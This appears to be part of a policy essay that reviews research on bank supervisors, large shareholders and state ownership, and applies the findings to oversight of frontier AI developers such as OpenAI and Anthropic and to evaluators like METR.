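According to the paper's summary, federal supervisors downgrade banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. That somewhat overstates the ratio for all downgrades, which is 1.6 to 1, but the ratio is 2.2 to 1 for downgrades to 3 or worse, which have the most serious consequences. State examiners also made more of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades.

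### What changed at the banks

In the quarters after a federal examination, banks reported slightly more bad loans, slightly lower profits and slightly more capital than after a state one. Nonperforming loans (mostly those at least 90 days overdue) were 0.04 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 1.16% of all loans. Return on assets was 0.017 points lower, compared with an average of 0.96%. The main capital ratio, which averaged about 16%, was 0.07 points higher, but this difference is only borderline significant. Lending grew at about the same rate under both supervisors.

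The federal examiner probably made the bank admit to losses it already had, rather than causing its loans to go bad. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found support for this in *Supervising Failing Banks*. Banks on the rotation were more likely to revise previously reported profits or capital after a federal examination than after a state one.

Banks could also anticipate federal examinations. Agarwal and colleagues found that some banks began adjusting their accounts in the two quarters before a federal visit. If these adjustments improved their ratings, the true gap between the supervisors is larger than 0.095.

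The researchers then tested whether leniency did any harm. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 40% wider in states where the bank failure rate was one standard deviation higher. Individual banks were also more likely to receive a rating of 4 or 5 later if the federal agency had rated them more harshly than the state had. A one-standard-deviation increase in that gap raised the likelihood by 40%.

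These are correlations, and the one with the failure rate is fragile. It disappeared when four measures of trouble in a state were included in the same calculation, though the link with the share of banks rated 4 or 5 remained. A collapsing property market could both increase failures in a state and give examiners more room to disagree, without leniency having caused the failures. The results for individual banks are harder to explain this way, because the calculation behind them allows for each bank's past ratings and for how much its supervisors disagreed in either direction.

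### Why the states were more lenient

The explanation best supported by the data is concern for the local economy. The gap widened by about half when state unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and by about a fifth when house price growth was one standard deviation slower. A state official may hesitate to downgrade a bank if that could reduce local jobs and lending, while a federal official has less reason to protect any one state's economy. I find this plausible, but a recession could also widen the gap by itself, because strict and lenient examiners will agree about healthy banks and a recession leaves fewer of them.

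Examiners' skill mattered too. States that spent a larger share of their budget on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, gave banks ratings closer to those of the federal agencies. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the size of the budget relative to the assets supervised made a detectable difference.

The evidence on fees is weaker. State departments charge the banks they supervise, but the Federal Reserve and the FDIC don't charge for examinations. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012), the first draft of the study, suggested that states might go easy on banks to avoid losing them and their fees. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, conceded in Rehm's report on that draft, *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, that the evidence for this wasn't conclusive.

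They had no data on fees, so they used bank size as a proxy, since bigger banks pay more, and found that states were especially lenient with big banks. But big banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand, so this result fits all three explanations. The 2013 version no longer presents capture by the industry as an explanation. The fee theory remains untested, even though it is the one most relevant to auditors whose clients pay them.

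Examiners might also go easy on banks where they hope to work. To test this, the researchers collected the CVs of former state examiners from a networking website and calculated what share had moved to jobs in finance. The states that sent the largest share into finance were the least lenient, the opposite of what we would expect if the hope of a job made examiners lenient. The researchers' explanation is that banks hire good examiners, who find more problems.

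That counts against the simplest version of the "revolving door" theory, in which officials earn future jobs by being soft. But the study compares whole states, so a few examiners could have done favours for particular banks without affecting their state's average. It also can't rule out that the temptation of a job in finance did some harm that skill outweighed, because the same figure stands for both that temptation and the quality of the staff. The researchers also tested measures of general corruption, such as convictions of public officials, and found no link with leniency.

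### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state officials, responded to the first draft in a letter, objecting mainly that the researchers had misunderstood how examinations work (CSBS 2012). It said that state and federal examiners share their findings, often visit together and usually agree on the rating, so the "lead agency" may only be the one that manages the work. Esther George, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, told Rehm much the same, so the objection came from the federal side as well as the states.

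If state and federal examiners agreed on every rating, though, it shouldn't matter which agency led the exam. Cooperation would normally make the measured gap between their ratings smaller than the real one. The result also held when the researchers left out the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which the two agencies usually examine jointly.

A bigger problem is that federal agencies tend to take over when a bank is already in difficulty, which would make them look strict. Correia and colleagues found that federal agencies led 87% of examinations in the last year before a bank failed, compared with 60% across all banks. To account for this, they used the rotation from before the 2008 financial crisis to predict which banks would face a federal examination early in the crisis. Banks due for one had ratings 0.22 points worse on average over the next five years. Because the rotation was set before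 the crisis, late federal takeovers can't explain that difference.

California's banking commissioner, Bill Haraf, told Rehm that a bank's condition can change in the 12 to 18 months between examinations. Over 15 years, though, state examiners would arrive after bad news about as often as federal ones. Haraf also considered the study biased because two of its four authors worked for the Federal Reserve. Seru replied that the Fed hadn't influenced what they wrote. CSBS said it couldn't challenge the calculations without the ratings, which are confidential. Two of the 2025 study's three authors also work for the Federal Reserve, so outsiders still can't easily check who is right.

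The association had a stronger case about the largest banks. The first draft opened with Washington Mutual, the biggest bank failure in American history, as an example of inconsistent supervision, but both agencies involved were federal. The association's other example was Citigroup. In November 2008, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, rated Citigroup's liquidity a middling 3 while preparing in case it had to close the company's national banks for lack of funds. When the head of the FDIC asked how that could be, the head of the OCC said the rating anticipated the effect of a rescue the FDIC was about to vote on. According to the association, supervisors never officially classed any of the largest rescued banks as a problem.

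These cases show that federal supervisors aren't necessarily strict, but they don't contradict the study's main finding, which concerns how the Federal Reserve and the FDIC rate smaller banks. The study's wider comparison is consistent with both. When Agarwal and colleagues added nationally chartered banks and followed those that changed supervisor, they couldn't distinguish the OCC's ratings from the states', though the estimate was too imprecise to show that they were equal.

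State and federal bank supervisors show that public overseers with the same powers to examine a company can differ consistently, so if AISI and METR disagreed about a model, another government agency might side with METR. The comparison can't show whether a private examiner would be stricter or more lenient than a public one, because all these supervisors are public bodies.

### Whether the stricter supervisor was right

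CSBS also objected that a harsher rating isn't necessarily a more accurate one. Correia and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. They studied every commercial bank examination from 2000 to 2023, a period in which about 550 banks failed.

Supervisors usually knew when a bank was about to fail. In the year before failure, 70% of ratings were a 5, and only 7% were a 1 or 2. Part of this accuracy is circular, because supervisors normally decide when to close a bank, and they tend to give it a 5 first. They were worse at spotting trouble early. Over the five years before failure, slightly more than half of the ratings were a 1 or 2. At longer range, simple figures from the banks' public accounts predicted failure better than ratings did.

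The researchers also used the crisis schedule to study the effects of strictness. They compared banks that had a federal examination within 18 months of the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 with banks that didn't, using the earlier rotation to remove the effect of federal agencies' choices.

| Effect of early federal examination, to the end of 2013 | Estimate | Average for comparison |
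|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bank failed | 3.2 percentage points higher | 3.4% |
| Time from Lehman's collapse to closure, if it failed | About 430 days shorter | 962 days |
| Cost to the deposit insurance fund, if it failed | 9 points of the bank's assets lower | 22% of assets |
| Growth in lending | 5.8 points lower | 14% |

Strict supervisors made banks admit losses and pay out less in dividends, and they closed more banks sooner. Each failure also cost less under strict supervisors, which suggests that lenient ones were letting some insolvent banks stay open and lose more money. But the cost estimate rests on only 116 failed banks and is borderline significant. Stricter supervisors may also have closed healthier banks, which would lower the cost of each failure even if those banks should have stayed open.

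Strict supervision reduced the loss per failed bank but caused more banks to fail. Suppose that 2% of banks fail under lenient supervision, costing the insurance fund 27% of their assets, and 5.2% fail under strict supervision, costing it 18%. These numbers roughly match the estimates. If the banks are of equal size, the fund would lose 54 cents per $100 of all banks' assets under the lenient supervisor and 94 cents under the strict one. The fund's losses alone don't show which supervisor is better, because the strict one would still be preferable if the lenient one's surviving banks were hiding losses that harmed the economy in other ways.

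Correia and colleagues decline to say whether American supervision is too strict or too lenient. Their results support the federal examiners' assessment of banks' losses, since banks under federal examiners recognised losses that others left off their books. How to handle those losses during a crisis is a separate decision. Some leniency may have let banks keep making useful loans. By 2018, the difference in lending between the two groups had faded.

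### Examiners who stay at the bank

The rotation covers only banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Supervisors examine larger banks jointly or continuously. The OCC's resident examiners at the largest national banks are the closest banking equivalent to METR's team inside Anthropic.

More attention from supervisors does seem to help at large banks. Correia and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, which found that banks that got more attention had less risky loans and steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

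Examiners who work inside a bank can still miss what is happening there. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades made in London, although the OCC had about 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left the trading unit's results out of some regular reports, and that the examiners had failed to follow up on warnings in the reports they did get. Silicon Valley Bank still had a satisfactory rating of 2 when it failed in March 2023.

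Long contact can also make examiners too trusting. In 2009, David Beim of Columbia Business School reviewed the New York Fed's supervision of banks at the request of its president. He interviewed its staff and reported that supervisors deferred too much to the banks. Interviews can't show how often this deference changed a rating. Large banks also don't alternate between resident and visiting examiners, so researchers can't measure the effect of stationing examiners at a bank as cleanly as they can measure the gap between state and federal supervisors.

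The research on smaller banks and on factories suggests how to limit the damage. In both, more experienced examiners and auditors tended to be tougher, but factory auditors were slightly more lenient at factories they already knew. An evaluator with staff inside several AI companies might therefore do best to keep them for years but move them between companies, if the companies would trust them with one another's secrets.

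## Large shareholders: does it matter who holds the stake?

State and federal bank examiners are all public officials, which limits what we can learn from comparing them about different kinds of overseer. Large shareholders are far more varied. A founder's family, a pension fund, a hedge fund, a rival company or a government can own a tenth of a company, and each usually gets the same number of votes. If the company does better under one than under another, votes alone can't explain the difference.

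A blockholder is a shareholder with a large stake, usually at least 5%, the level at which American law requires disclosure. *Blockholders* (Edmans and Holderness, 2016), a survey of the research, points out that no theory supports that threshold. It cites a finding that 96% of listed American companies have at least one shareholder above it.

### Why a large shareholder bothers to oversee

Overseeing managers costs money, and the benefits go to every shareholder in proportion to their stake. A shareholder who owns a fraction s of a company therefore gains by stopping a mistake only if

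s × V > k

where V is the value the mistake would destroy and k is the cost of finding and stopping it. Suppose a bad acquisition would waste $50 million and a campaign against it would cost $1 million. A shareholder with 5% would save $2.5 million and should act. One with 0.1% would save $50,000 and should hope that somebody else acts. If every stake were that small, nobody would.

Blockholders have two ways to influence managers. The first is to intervene, which economists call "voice". In a survey of institutional investors that Edmans and Holderness cite, the most common method was talking to top management, followed by voting against management and talking to the board without managers present.

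The second is "exit", or selling the shares. A large sale pushes the price down, which hurts managers who own shares or whose pay depends on the price. A blockholder also has more reason than a small shareholder to look for bad news, because it has more shares to sell before the news gets out. But a very large stake is hard to sell without making the price collapse, so the threat of exit can weaken as the stake grows.

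Either threat can work without anyone carrying it out, so a quiet blockholder isn't necessarily passive. A blockholder can also do harm. It might steer contracts to another company it owns, or interfere so often that managers stop looking for new projects.

### The same stake in new hands

The simplest evidence that the holder matters comes from sales of whole blocks, which change a stake's owner but not its size. Edmans and Holderness cite a 1991 study by Barclay and Holderness in which such trades raised the company's market value by 16%. They think the blocks moved to better monitors. However, buyers choose which blocks to buy, and other investors may have taken the purchase as a sign that the shares were cheap.

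Cronqvist and Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Large Shareholders and Corporate Policies*, followed individual blockholders across large American companies. In simplified form, their method splits a company's results into parts:

result = company's usual level + effect of the year + effect of its particular blockholders

It is hard to judge a shareholder's influence from a single company, since something else might have changed when the shareholder arrived. But if debt rises above its usual level at several companies where the same investor holds a large stake, the investor becomes a likelier explanation. Cronqvist and Fahlenbrach found differences of this kind between large shareholders in their companies' investment, finances, executive pay and performance.

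*Large Shareholders Impact Companies' Profitability, Policies* (2006), Ohio State University's account of a 2006 draft, describes a study of 1,642 large shareholders from 1996 to 2001. The study measured performance by return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of what a company owns. When the shareholders are ranked from worst to best, the one a quarter of the way up was associated with returns 3 percentage points below average, and the one three quarters of the way up with returns 7 points above. For a company that would otherwise earn 5%, those differences would mean a return of 2% or 12%.

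The true range is probably narrower, because chance also spreads out the estimates. If no shareholder had any effect but chance moved each estimate by a standard deviation of 5 points, the same two positions in the ranking would still be about 6.7 points apart. Cronqvist and Fahlenbrach's tests indicate that chance can't explain all the differences, but it could easily explain some of the 10 points.

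The draft also reported higher returns at companies whose blockholders were associated with higher pay for chief executives, and lower returns where blockholders were associated with acquisitions in unrelated businesses.

Activist investors, pension funds and other companies had the strongest effects, and banks had some of the weakest. The draft placed insurers and money managers in the middle, but Edmans and Holderness, summarising the published article, put them at the bottom with the banks. A strong effect isn't necessarily good, since a shareholder could consistently make companies much worse.

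Effects were larger for blockholders with bigger stakes, a board seat or a direct role in management, and for those with a single decision maker. A pension fund and a hedge fund that each own 5% and only read the annual report may behave much alike. If both sit on the board, their different aims and skills are more likely to matter. In the invented example at the start, the gap between a bold auditor and a timid one also grew as access deepened. But a board seat brings power as well as information, and investors who intend to change a company are the most likely to ask for one, so the study doesn't show that access alone caused the larger effects.

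### Whether shareholders change companies or choose them

An investor that likes heavy borrowing may buy stakes in companies that were about to borrow anyway. The companies would then resemble one another even if the investor never spoke to a manager.

Cronqvist and Fahlenbrach found that policies changed after a blockholder arrived and not in the years before. This rules out the explanation that investors simply bought companies that already had the policies they liked, but investors may still have been good at predicting change. The earlier working paper, *Large Shareholders and Corporate Policies* (2007), concluded that the evidence fitted influence for activists, pension funds, companies, individuals and private equity firms, and selection for mutual funds.

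Assigning blockholders to companies by lottery would show whether they matter, as the Gujarat lottery did for auditors, but nobody has done this. The nearest substitute is an instrument, something that affects whether a company has a blockholder but is otherwise unconnected to the company's performance. In *Estimating the Effects of Large Shareholders Using a Geographic Instrument*, Becker, Cronqvist and Fahlenbrach (2011) used where rich people live. Individuals who buy large stakes tend to buy close to home, at a median distance of 28.5 miles from the company. They therefore divided the number of wealthy individuals in each state by the number of listed companies based there. Moving from a state at the 25th percentile of this ratio to one at the 75th raised the chance that a company had an outside individual as a blockholder from 8.7% to 12.8%.

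Such shareholders chose smaller companies that were doing relatively badly. After allowing for that choice, Becker and colleagues found that having one improved performance, raised payouts to shareholders, and reduced investment, cash holdings and executive pay. It also made the shares harder to trade. A plain comparison of companies with and without blockholders would have understated the benefit, because the companies with blockholders were doing worse to begin with.

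The result depends on local wealth having no other effect on companies. Becker and colleagues took their wealth figures from inheritance records, so that recent local successes would count for less, and showed that the measure doesn't predict blocks held by managers or institutions. Those checks help, but a small error could still matter a great deal. In its simplest form, an estimate of this kind is

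effect of a blockholder = difference in performance ÷ difference in the chance of having one

The chance differs by only 4.1 percentage points. If companies in wealthier states earned returns 0.2 points higher for an unrelated reason, the method would overstate the effect of blockholders by almost 5 points (0.2 ÷ 0.041).

Edmans and Holderness say they have never seen a credible instrument for blockholders outside an experiment. They also cite a review of more than 800 papers on corporate governance that found 75 natural experiments, and no one had used any of them to study outside blockholders. Despite this, they recommend that researchers test the rival explanations one at a time.

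An investor that buys more than 5% of an American company files a form called a 13D if it plans to influence the company, or a shorter 13G if it doesn't. A 2008 study of activist hedge funds by Brav, Jiang, Partnoy and Thomas found that share prices rose 7% to 8% more than expected around the time a fund filed a 13D. The companies still improved when the fund had already owned a significant stake before filing. In those cases the shareholder was the same and the stake roughly the same, but the fund now intended to intervene, so skill at picking shares can't easily explain the improvement.

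Becker and colleagues compare companies that have a certain kind of blockholder with companies that don't, so their results show the value of having an overseer but not which overseer is best. Only the block trades and the tracking of individual shareholders provide direct evidence on whether the shareholder's identity matters, and both are more exposed to the selection problem. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that large shareholders affect companies, but weaker evidence on how much it matters who they are.

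### Financial institutions and everyone else

*Block Diversity and Governance* (Israelsen, Schwartz-Ziv and Weston, 2021) divides large shareholders into financial institutions, which invest other people's money, and all others, such as individuals, families and private companies.

| Average blockholder | Financial | Nonfinancial |
|---|---|---|
| Files as an active investor | 7.1% | 45.4% |
| Size of stake | 8.1% | 15.7% |
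| Blocks held at the same time | More than 10 | 1.18 |
| Time a stake lasts | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| Based within 50 miles of the company | 7% | 12.4% |

They also analysed what both kinds of investor wrote about their plans in 48,863 active filings. About a quarter of the financial institutions used stock phrases such as "maximize shareholder value" or "undervalued", compared with 3.3% of the nonfinancial blockholders. More than a third of the nonfinancial blockholders discussed electing or nominating directors, compared with a fifth of the institutions.

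The two kinds of investor clearly oversee differently, but the table shows why the difference can't be attributed to identity alone. Nonfinancial blockholders have stakes twice as large and usually only one company to watch. A mutual fund with 16% of a single local company might behave more like a family. Israelsen and colleagues found that the differences persisted among investors with similar time horizons, which rules out time horizon as the explanation but leaves others, such as stake size.

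Share prices rose more when a nonfinancial blockholder bought into a small or risky company than when a financial one did. Investors apparently expected nonfinancial blockholders' closer attention to be worth more at such companies. At companies with nonfinancial blockholders, outside activists made fewer proposals and succeeded less often. It is unclear from the study whether these companies had less need of outside pressure or their main owners were good at resisting it.

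Israelsen and colleagues also found that several studies of how index funds oversee companies may have credited the funds with the influence of families and founders, a mistake that anyone comparing overseers could make. The studies compared companies just on either side of the boundary between two share indexes, the Russell 1000 and the Russell 2000. These companies are about the same size, but index funds own more of those at the top of the Russell 2000, so the studies treated the boundary as a natural experiment. But Russell leaves out shares held by nonfinancial blockholders, such as families and founders, when it calculates a company's weight in the index. Ownership by those investors therefore jumps at the boundary too, by 15.4% compared with 3.2% for index funds.

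### One blockholder discourages another

Most listed companies have more than one blockholder, but large blockholders tend not to hold stakes in the same company. *Blockholder Heterogeneity, Multiple Blocks, and the Dance between Blockholders* (Hadlock and Schwartz-Ziv, 2019) covers 113,941 yearly records of blocks in American companies from 2001 to 2014. The presence of one blockholder reduced the chance of finding another by more than a third for stakes of 10% or more, whoever held them, and for stakes of any size held by nonfinancial blockholders.

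To check whether one blockholder was deterring the next, the researchers looked at individuals who gave up their stakes because of death, illness or old age, which have little to do with the company's prospects. After these exits, more new blockholders than usual arrived. Small financial stakes, by contrast, often appeared together. But when a scandal in 2003 forced some mutual funds to sell, other financial blockholders neither rushed in nor left, so the funds had probably just liked the same companies.

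Theories of blockholders offer two reasons for the crowding out. A second monitor gains less if the first is already doing the work, and a dominant owner can stop a newcomer from getting any private advantage from its stake. The first reason could apply to AI, since a funder or government might see METR inside Anthropic and decide that a second evaluator would be a waste of money, even if METR's team lacked expertise in an area such as biological weapons. Anyone who wants several overseers at one developer may therefore have to require or pay for them.

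### Do mixed overseers get in each other's way?

*Is Blockholder Diversity Detrimental?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Volkova, 2025) found that companies with several types of blockholder performed worse than those with only one type. The harm was greatest when uncertainty was high. Companies with mixed blockholders also faced more lawsuits.

Part of the evidence comes from disclosure rules. Investors learn about some stakes only after a delay, on dates fixed in advance, so companies and blockholders can't choose when the news comes out. When a disclosure revealed that a company's blockholders had become more diverse, its share price tended to fall. This shows that other investors expected the diversity to harm the company, but they may have been wrong.

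*Blockholders Diversity* (Volkova, 2016), an earlier draft by one of the two researchers, estimated the size of the harm. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity lowered a company's value by 0.27 standard deviations. More diverse shareholders made more proposals, but each proposal won less support, and the companies invested less. Volkova also sorted blockholders into random groups 100,000 times and measured diversity using those groups. The effects were stronger with the real types than in 98% of the random trials, so they probably aren't due simply to having many blockholders.

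A summary on Volkova's website, also titled *Is Blockholder Diversity Detrimental?*, compares these shareholders to the animals in a fable by Ivan Krylov, in which a swan, a crayfish and a pike try to pull a wagon. The swan flies up, the crayfish crawls backwards and the pike heads for the water, so the wagon stays where it is.

This warning is less serious for AI because most overseers only inspect companies and don't help run them. Two evaluators can disagree completely and both still be useful, because neither needs the other's agreement for its report to have value. In the example at the start, an overseer with deep access found 12 of 20 planted faults. Adding a second overseer with the same success rate, whose misses were independent of the first's, would raise the expected total to 16.8, because each fault would have only a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 chance of escaping both. If the second overseer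 had exactly the same blind spots as the first, the total would stay at 12.

The warning applies more to overseers that can give orders. One authority might tell a developer to keep its agents' logs for years so that investigators can read them, while another tells it to delete them to protect users' privacy. The developer could then use the disagreement as an excuse to obey neither. Schwartz-Ziv and Volkova found that mixed blockholders did the most damage when uncertainty was high, as it is in frontier AI. A sensible division would let several kinds of overseer inspect developers and publish their findings, but give one body the final say on any particular order.

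Schwartz-Ziv and Volkova measured companies' performance, which is another reason not to apply the result directly to frontier AI companies. Volkova's draft suggests that divided owners slow investment, which may be bad for shareholders but could be good for everyone else if the company is building dangerous systems.

### Who owns OpenAI and Anthropic

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it said that its nonprofit foundation owned about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Later share sales will have changed these figures. The foundation has a special right to appoint and remove the company's directors, whatever the size of its stake, and its safety committee can stop a release. At the time of the reorganisation, though, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's, and most of the foundation's wealth was in OpenAI's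 shares. Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat on the board in 2024. Its right to use OpenAI's models comes from a commercial contract, not from its shares.

Anthropic's largest known outside investors have had money at stake but little formal power. Court documents from early 2025 showed that Google owned about 14% of the company but had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. Amazon had invested $8 billion, also without a board seat. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect most of the directors, though a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers. Investors in private companies usually negotiate a right to see financial accounts, but neither company has announced that any shareholder may read agent logs or safety tests as METR can. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026)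 reports that Anthropic is preparing to list its shares. A listing would make more of its finances public and make it easier for investors to sell, but it would not give votes to holders of non-voting shares.

### Company value and public safety

Nearly all studies of blockholders measure the quality of oversight by whether it raises profits or the share price. That test is reasonable for faults that would hurt the company itself, such as a wasteful acquisition, but it works badly when other people bear the harm.

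Suppose that releasing a model would add $10 billion to the value of a developer worth $500 billion, but with a 1% chance of an accident that does $2 trillion of damage. The shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, and they should favour the release. The expected damage to everyone is 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, so the public should oppose the release unless customers would gain a great deal from the model. Better information about the danger wouldn't necessarily change a shareholder's vote, because the shareholder could still expect to profit.

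Edmans and Holderness describe smaller harms of this kind. The price of a company's bonds fell 3.9% when an activist hedge fund announced its stake, and another 4.5% over the following year, so some of the shareholders' gain may have come at the lenders' expense. Another study found that air fares were higher where the same investors owned shares in competing airlines. One explanation is that such investors gain little when one of their airlines takes passengers from another, so the airlines compete less.

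For AI, that second effect could benefit the public. Microsoft, already a large shareholder in OpenAI, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. An investor with stakes in both has less reason to want either to cut corners to beat the other. But Microsoft and Google also sell their own AI and rent computing power to developers, and both lines of business benefit from fast growth.

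Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors have priced speed but not risk. They cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. In their view, companies with commitments on that scale can't slow down. They don't measure investors' influence on any particular decision. A shareholder with most of its wealth in one developer also has good reason to fear a ruinous accident. Still, such large commitments are easier to meet if revenue keeps growing quickly.

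An owner with a wider purpose may be unable to resist this pressure even if it has legal control. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which then controlled the company, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, many of whom had a financial interest in the company, threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

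## The state as regulator and as owner

A government can see inside a company by using legal authority, such as California's subpoena to OpenAI and the EU's enforcement powers, or by owning part of it. A large enough stake can bring a board seat, and a director sees documents that an inspector might not know to ask for. But an owner also gains when the company does well, so if one part of the government delays a product or fines the company, another part loses money.

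### American stakes since 2025

The United States has invested in around ten companies during President Trump's second term, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI proposes a 5% stake to the US Government*. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* reports that the Pentagon put $400 million into MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, in July 2025 for an effective stake of 15%. In August, the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It became the largest shareholder in both companies. The government presents these stakes as permanent, whereas it bought into General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG during the 2008 financial crisis to rescue them and promised to sell once they recovered.

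Owning shares in a company doesn't necessarily give a government access to its internal information. Intel announced that the US government would have no board seat or information rights, and would vote with the board on most matters. Although the government is Intel's largest shareholder, it therefore has little more right to see the company's internal tests than a small investor does. At US Steel, the government owns no equity but has a "golden share" that lets it veto decisions such as plant closures.

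The Intel stake seems to have given the president a personal interest in the company's success. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* notes that Trump stopped calling for Intel's chief executive to resign once the government took its stake. He has since boasted that the stake is worth more than $60 billion. But Trump had also met the chief executive between his call for the resignation and the deal, so the shares may not have changed his mind.

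### A public share in AI developers

In June 2026, Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) adds that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Trump's stated aim was to make the American people rich (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026).

Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government 5% of the company, a stake that would have been worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. Sam Altman wanted other American developers to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays dividends. Congress might have to approve the plan, and no other developer had publicly agreed. Around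 the start of October, TIME asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source had told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no such talks.

The argument for the fund is that AI may make a few companies very rich while putting other people out of work, so the public should own some of the gains. As reported, the proposals concern money and don't include access to models, staff or safety records.

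The timing of the talks raised concern because OpenAI was discussing a gift of shares with a government that was deciding who could use its product. The White House had just asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners, and export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models until the end of June. But Altman had advocated public stakes since early 2025, according to The Brussels Times, well before these restrictions.

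A 5% stake would only modestly increase the government's financial interest in a company. The federal government already taxes profits at 21%, so owning 5% of what is left would raise its share of each dollar of taxable profit from 21 cents to about 25. The political effect could be larger, because presidents are more likely to boast about a company's share price than about the tax it pays.

### Public and private plants under the same laws

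*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) examines whether publicly owned facilities obey environmental law as well as private ones that do similar work under the same rules. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

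| Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Power plants and hospitals with high-priority violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water utilities' health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utilities' monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Clean air violators that received any sanction | 1% less likely | No |
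| Clean air violators that received a fine | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Water violators that faced formal enforcement | 3% less likely | No |

The first two differences each amount to about one extra facility per 100 in a given year, because most facilities of both kinds complied. The evidence is stronger for violations than for penalties, where only the difference in fines is clearly larger than chance would produce. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the clean air comparison to every kind of large polluter, the difference in violations was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because those public and private facilities had less in common.

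They explain the results by comparing the costs of obeying and disobeying. In simplified form, a facility complies when

D + R < pF + L

D is the cost of the equipment and R is the extra cost of raising the money for it. F is the fine, p is the chance of having to pay it, and L is whatever else a violation costs, such as lost customers or a lower share price. A private company can often pass the cost on to its customers, but a public manager has to persuade politicians or voters to accept higher bills, so R is higher for public bodies. They also have less to fear from competitors or investors, so L is lower.

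The chance of paying, p, is lower because public owners have allies in legislatures and tend to do better on appeal. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption from Congress. Regulators also have reasons to hold back. A fine on a town's water utility takes money from the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and the regulator can't realistically close the town's only water supplier.

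Public facilities might instead break more rules because they are older or poorer. Konisky and Teodoro controlled for differences between states and years, facility size, and poverty, income and unemployment in the surrounding county. For water utilities, they also controlled for the source of the water and whether the system was first listed after 1981, which is a crude measure of age. The clean air comparison has no measure of age, and a county's poverty is a poor guide to a particular hospital's budget, so age and poverty could still explain some of the gap.

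They explain the monitoring violations less well. A water utility commits one when, for example, it takes samples too rarely or reports a problem late, which has little to do with old pipes. Yet the gap between public and private utilities was wider for these violations than for unsafe water. Staff shortages could cause them, but Konisky and Teodoro treat such shortages as part of their own explanation, since public managers find it harder to get money.

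Local governments owned about 95% of the public water utilities and 87% of the public power plants, while state and federal agencies enforced the rules. So the study mostly shows governments being more lenient with other governments. A government that regulated its own company would also have a financial reason to be lenient.

The study also concerns facilities that governments own wholly or almost wholly. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and fined it $100 million, the government's shares would lose about $5 million in value and private investors would bear the rest, so OpenAI would still have good reason to avoid the fine. The results are therefore a stronger warning against nationalising a developer than against buying a small part of one.

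Teodoro and Konisky's policy brief on the same research, *Environmental Regulation* (2015), suggests subsidies to help public bodies comply, different incentives for regulators, and privatisation. Konisky cautions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) that privatisation can bring its own problems, including a loss of accountability.

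### Governments as investors

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money, are a closer match for the proposed AI fund. *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) compared 1,018 share purchases by these funds from 1980 to 2012 with 5,975 by private financial investors. Share prices rose 0.84% more than expected when a state fund bought in, and 4.82% more than expected when a private investor did. Much of that gap arose because state funds usually chose larger, more profitable companies and bought smaller stakes. After adjusting for such differences, a gap of 1.31 percentage points remained.

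Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that state funds add less value than private investors more likely because of political interference than because they avoid confrontation. State funds did take board seats less often, in 9% of their investments compared with 25% for private investors. But the gap in value was wider when a state fund took a large stake and a board seat, and it should have been narrower if passivity were the main problem. The gap was also wider when politicians controlled the fund and bought larger stakes, and those companies later had lower profitability and sales growth.

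They found no such discount for Norway's fund, which has a reputation for independence from politicians, but its purchases averaged only 0.34% of a company and it took no board seats in the sample. It may have done no harm either because it was independent or because it had so little influence. An American fund that copied Norway would probably be a harmless owner but would learn very little about how developers test their models. State funds behave differently at home, where they took board seats in 30% of their investments, compared with 7% abroad.

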